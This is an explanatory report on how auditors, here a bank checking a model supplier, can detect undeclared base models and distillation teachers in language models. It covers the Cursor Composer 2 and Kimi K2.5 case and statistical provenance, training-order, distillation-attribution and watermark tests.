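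Negative results, however many, can't establish a detection method's recall, the share of undeclared training data it catches. But the bank can make one specific claim riskier for the developer to make. If the developer states that it kept a particular benchmark out of the training data, and the model assigns clearly higher probability to the questions in their published order than in other orders, the bank has good evidence that the statement is false. If the model shows no such difference, the bank still has only the developer's word.

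## Whether undeclared base models and teachers can be detected

A developer can omit a model, as well as a dataset, from its declared inputs. On March 19, 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched Composer 2, a programming model it had built by continuing to train Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), the launch post called Composer 2 "frontier-level" and credited its gains to Cursor's first run of continued pretraining, without naming Kimi K2.5.

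eWeek reports that users spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees who had examined the model. Lee Robinson of Cursor then said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, admitted that it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog". Willison (2026) reproduced a statement in which Moonshot confirmed the connection and said that Cursor had access to Kimi under an authorized commercial partnership, through the hosting company Fireworks AI.

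Cursor could therefore have filled in the lineage field of a bill of materials without research. Its customers, including some 50,000 businesses, found out because a name leaked. Neither report mentions a statistical test. If Cursor had removed every trace of the name, outsiders would have had to infer the connection from the model's behavior.

How hard it is to detect an undeclared base model or teacher depends on what the new model took from it. A model built on Kimi starts from Kimi's weights, while a student model trained on Kimi's answers would receive only text, which leaves a much fainter trace. The bank has reason to ask about both, because a base model comes with its own license and training data, and a teacher can pass on faults, sometimes through data that looks meaningless, as in subliminal learning.

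### Comparing answers with a possible base

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so the result tends to answer like its base. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this into a test:

1. Choose prompts that different models are likely to continue differently. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model adds "be".
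2. Give the same prompts to the suspect model, the possible base, and several unrelated models of a similar kind.
3. For each of these other models, calculate the share of prompts on which it produces the same first token as the suspect.
4. Check whether the suspect agrees with the possible base significantly more often than with every unrelated model.

The unrelated models are needed because all language models agree to some extent. Suppose the bank's supplier says that it trained its model from scratch. On 1,000 prompts, the model agrees with Kimi 56 percent of the time and with the closest unrelated model 48 percent of the time. The test statistic is

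z = (a − b) / √(2p(1 − p) / T)

where a and b are the two rates of agreement, p is their average and T is the number of prompts. Here z is 3.6, and chance would produce a value that high about twice in 10,000 tests. With only 100 prompts, the same rates would give a z of 1.1, which chance would produce about 13 percent of the time.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. In the table, precision is the share of the test's positive results that were right, and recall is the share of derived models whose base the test found.

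| Prompts | Precision, models of 1 to 4 billion parameters | Recall | Precision, models under 1 billion | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95 percent and recall was 80 to 90 percent. Results were similar with only 500 prompts when the researchers chose those on which the known models disagreed most. The bank could run this many queries, and the test needs only the suspect model's text output.

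More prompts increased recall but reduced precision, because with enough data the test also picks up slight similarities that have other causes, such as two developers training on much the same text. The choice of unrelated models used for comparison matters even more. A medical model, for example, will seem suspiciously close to another medical model if the comparison models are all general chatbots. With only four comparison models, picked at random, precision on the smaller and more varied models fell below 10 percent.

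Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, reduce this problem by looking for shared mistakes. The name comes from manuscript studies, where scholars infer that one copy descends from another because it repeats the same errors. The test uses multiple-choice questions that the possible base model consistently gets wrong in a way that unrelated models seldom do. In one example, a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model gave the same answer as the original on 39 of 40 selected questions, and an unrelated model did so on 10. On 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21. Across 770 pairs of models, the test found 87.8 percent of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

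A model may also have several ancestors, because developers often fine-tune models that are themselves fine-tuned. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) test whether any candidate is unusually close to the suspect model, set the closest one aside as a likely ancestor, and repeat until no remaining candidate is unusually close. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the method found both in 96 percent of cases and named 2.1 models on average.

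All these researchers assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade the test. Nikolić and colleagues also expect their test to miss models that have changed a great deal from their base model. By Robinson's figure, Cursor used three times as much compute on Composer 2 as had gone into the base, so that test might have missed the link to Kimi.

### Using the order of the training data

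Similar answers never prove that one model was built from another. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, show that models trained independently on similar data can resemble each other more than a fine-tuned model resembles its base. They therefore look for a trace of the random order in which one developer shuffled its training data, because two developers can't share that order by accident.

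A model predicts a text better after training on it, but this advantage fades as training continues. A suspect model descended from the base should therefore predict examples the base saw late in training slightly better than those it saw early. The tester measures how well the suspect predicts a sample of these examples and correlates the results with their position in the training order.

The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over many examples. For a correlation r over n examples, the test statistic is approximately

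r × √n

With a correlation of 0.01, the test statistic is about 1 for 10,000 examples, which could easily occur by chance, and about 10 for a million, which would almost never occur by chance.

This method has the same guarantee against false accusations as the test that uses the order of test questions. If the base model's developer shuffled the training data at random, a tester who accepts only results that would occur by chance 1 time in 1,000 will wrongly accuse one unrelated model in 1,000. Similar training data can't cause a false alarm here, although it can when testers compare models' answers.

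Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. For all but six, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was at most 1 in 100 million. The three weakest results came from models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. The trace was still detectable in an OLMo model after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, although this took 256 million tokens of queries.

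The test also revealed a probable error in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use. The model was trained on a dataset without duplicates, according to its documentation, but its predictions followed the training order of the version with duplicates. The probability of this happening by chance was about 1 in 10^60. Anyone who relied on the declared dataset would probably have been studying the wrong one.

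The test was possible because the makers of Pythia had published their data in training order. The tester also needs the suspect model's token probabilities, or enough of its output to estimate them. Moonshot could run the test on Composer 2 if it had kept a record of its training order, but the bank could do so only if Moonshot published that record. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers who want to keep their data secret could disclose the order of a harmless part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles.

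### Finding a teacher

A student model trained on a teacher's answers does not inherit the teacher's weights or training order. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapt the reference-model test from membership inference, using an earlier version of the student as the reference. They ask several candidate teachers the same questions and look for the one whose answers became most predictable to the student.

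Suppose the average log-probabilities per token are as follows:

| Source of the answers | Current student | Earlier version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | −0.60 | −0.90 | 0.30 |
| Candidate B | −0.40 | −0.45 | 0.05 |

The current student predicts B's answers better, but so did the earlier version, so A is the likelier teacher.

Rawat and colleagues trained 19 students of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on answers from one of three teachers. The test identified the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19. Without the student's earlier version, the same measurements never identified two of the three teachers. The test also picked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, out of ten candidates for all seven published models whose makers say they trained them on its answers. In one small student, the signal first appeared after training on only 32 of its teacher's answers.

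The test depends on access to the teacher's reasoning. It failed on all seven published models when it used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers. Many commercial models hide their reasoning or show only a summary, so they are hard to test as teachers. When unusual instructions changed the teacher's writing style, the test found the right teacher for only two of four students, or three of four after a correction.

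In all these trials, the true teacher was among the candidates. An auditor usually can't assume this, and so needs a threshold below which to name no model. With a threshold set on other students of the same teachers, the test found the teacher for 13 of the 19 students and identified no other model when the true teacher was missing. With a threshold set without any students of the teacher in question, which is the situation of an auditor who suspects a new teacher, the test wrongly identified another model in 5 of 19 cases.

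### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues then tested well-known models whose developers have not said whether they used another company's outputs.

| Model | Earlier model used for comparison | Candidates ranked at or near the top |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1, by a wide margin |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview |
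| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | GPT-2 XL | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview |

The evidence is strongest for QwQ-32B because it can be compared closely with its preview version, and DeepSeek-R1 was released between the two. The preview appeared in November 2024, DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and the finished QwQ-32B in March 2025.

DeepSeek-R1's predictions of special characters are a further clue that it may have learned from OpenAI's o1. Both o1 and o3 use these characters unusually often, and students trained on o1's answers become better at predicting them than at predicting their plain equivalents. The difference was between 0.06 and 0.07 in four students known to have learned from o1, and 0.94 in DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek may have used o1's answers far more heavily, but the larger difference could also come from comparing DeepSeek-R1 with a much older and smaller model. Some Gemma models, which the researchers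 did not expect to have learned from o1, also showed a difference of up to 0.04.

The result for GPT-OSS is weak evidence. OpenAI has published no suitable earlier version, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, which is so much older that almost any modern text would show a large gain. They call their conclusion about GPT-OSS highly uncertain and describe all three cases as a preliminary exploration. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of training on American models' outputs, so it would be especially useful for an independent group to repeat the DeepSeek test.

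### When the earlier version is missing

Someone who buys a finished model may not know which earlier version to compare it with, and a wrong choice can prevent a test from identifying the teacher. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models that various groups had made by further training two students of DeepSeek-R1. On math questions, the test by Rawat and colleagues identified the teacher for all 12 when it used the version from before the students learned from DeepSeek-R1. It did so for only three when it used the version from just afterward, because both models being compared had already learned from DeepSeek-R1.

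Jang and colleagues' own method needs neither an earlier version nor probabilities. It replaces every word with its part of speech, so that "the fee is low" becomes article, noun, verb, adjective, and counts sequences of three to five of these labels. It then checks whether the suspect's counts are closer to one candidate's than the usual similarity among the candidates would explain. The method identified DeepSeek-R1 for all 12 models, on both math and conversation. On conversation, the test by Rawat and colleagues identified it for at most four of them, even with the right earlier version.

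The bank could use this method on a rented model, since it needs only text, and 100 questions were enough in the experiment. But all 12 models had the same original teacher, and other teachers' outputs may be less distinctive. Accuracy fell sharply when the candidates included models closely related to the teacher. Further training on other text could also erase the trace, so Jang and colleagues warn that finding no teacher doesn't show that the developer used none.

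### Models that learned from the same models

Closely related models are common because developers often build on each other's models, and Adhikesaven and colleagues found the records of these links scattered across many documents. Rawat and colleagues had difficulty finding models for a clean experiment. They mostly paired students and teachers from different American companies, assuming that legal restrictions made earlier copying between them less likely.

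Suppose o1's answers helped train DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-R1's answers helped train the bank's base model. The base model may then resemble both. A test might identify o1, which the developer never used, or DeepSeek-R1, even though the trait that worries the bank began with o1. The source is even harder to identify when one model writes an answer and another rephrases it, and Rawat and colleagues don't know which of the two their test would pick out.

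Web data also links models in ways no developer chose, as it did with Claude 3 and Claude 4. A later version of a model is usually trained on newer web pages than the earlier version, so it may better predict a popular chatbot's answers even if its developer never queried that chatbot. The student that was detected after 32 examples was fine-tuned on nothing else, and the same examples would be far more diluted in a web collection. Still, nobody has measured how much accidental exposure it takes to produce a positive result. These tests can show that a model learned from text like a teacher's, but not how that text got into its training data.

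### Marking the teacher's text in advance

The tests described so far look for fingerprints, which are distinctive traits that arise naturally in training. A developer can also add a watermark to its model's answers, and the watermark can survive in a student model trained on those answers.

In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) detect a watermarked teacher by calculating how training on the suspect's text would change the weights of a small separate model. They do the same with text that the teacher wrote under its real key and under 999 decoy keys. They then remove the changes that text from unmarked models also causes, and check which key's changes best match the suspect's. As with a planted string, the number of alternatives sets the false-positive rate, which is 0.1 percent with 1,000 keys.

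At that rate, the test detected 79 percent of 1,200 student models when the watermark's choice of each word depended on one preceding token, and 45 percent when it depended on three. An older detector identified 29 percent and 1.3 percent in the same two cases.

The test works only if the student learned mainly from marked text. It did no better than chance when a tenth or less of the training examples carried the watermark, and it detected more than 90 percent of students, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, only when about three-quarters did. A copier can therefore hide easily by mixing sources, but a developer whose data contains a little chatbot text from the web is also unlikely to be flagged. Detection also depends on the subject of the questions. For one group of students that had learned math from the teacher, the test detected 83 percent with math questions but only 4 percent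 with programming questions. Fine-tuning on unmarked text also made the watermark undetectable in most cases.

Anthropic now adds watermarks to Claude's text and says that they may persist through some editing. Chang and colleagues did not test Claude, so how well its watermark would survive in a student model is unknown. Only Anthropic, or someone it authorizes, could check a student for the watermark, because the test requires the key. Watermarks therefore mainly help a company protect its own model. To check its supplier's model, the bank would have to ask the developer of each possible teacher to run the test. The test would also miss any text that a teacher generated before its developer introduced the watermark.

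### Sources that nobody thinks to test

Each of these tests compares the suspect with something that belongs to a particular source, such as its answers, training order or key. As with undeclared datasets, the tester has to think of the source and have access to it. The bank can test the popular open base models in a day or two, and a clear match would contradict a supplier's claim to have trained from scratch. If it finds no match, the supplier may still have started from a model the bank didn't test.

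The list of candidate teachers can't include a private model, because outsiders can't query it. If the unnamed specialized models in OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra were never released, testing Astra against public models might identify no teacher, or a public relative of the real one. The test by Rawat and colleagues sometimes identified the wrong model in this way when the true teacher was missing from the candidates. To learn about a private teacher, the bank depends on the supplier naming it, or on a slip like the one that exposed Composer 2.
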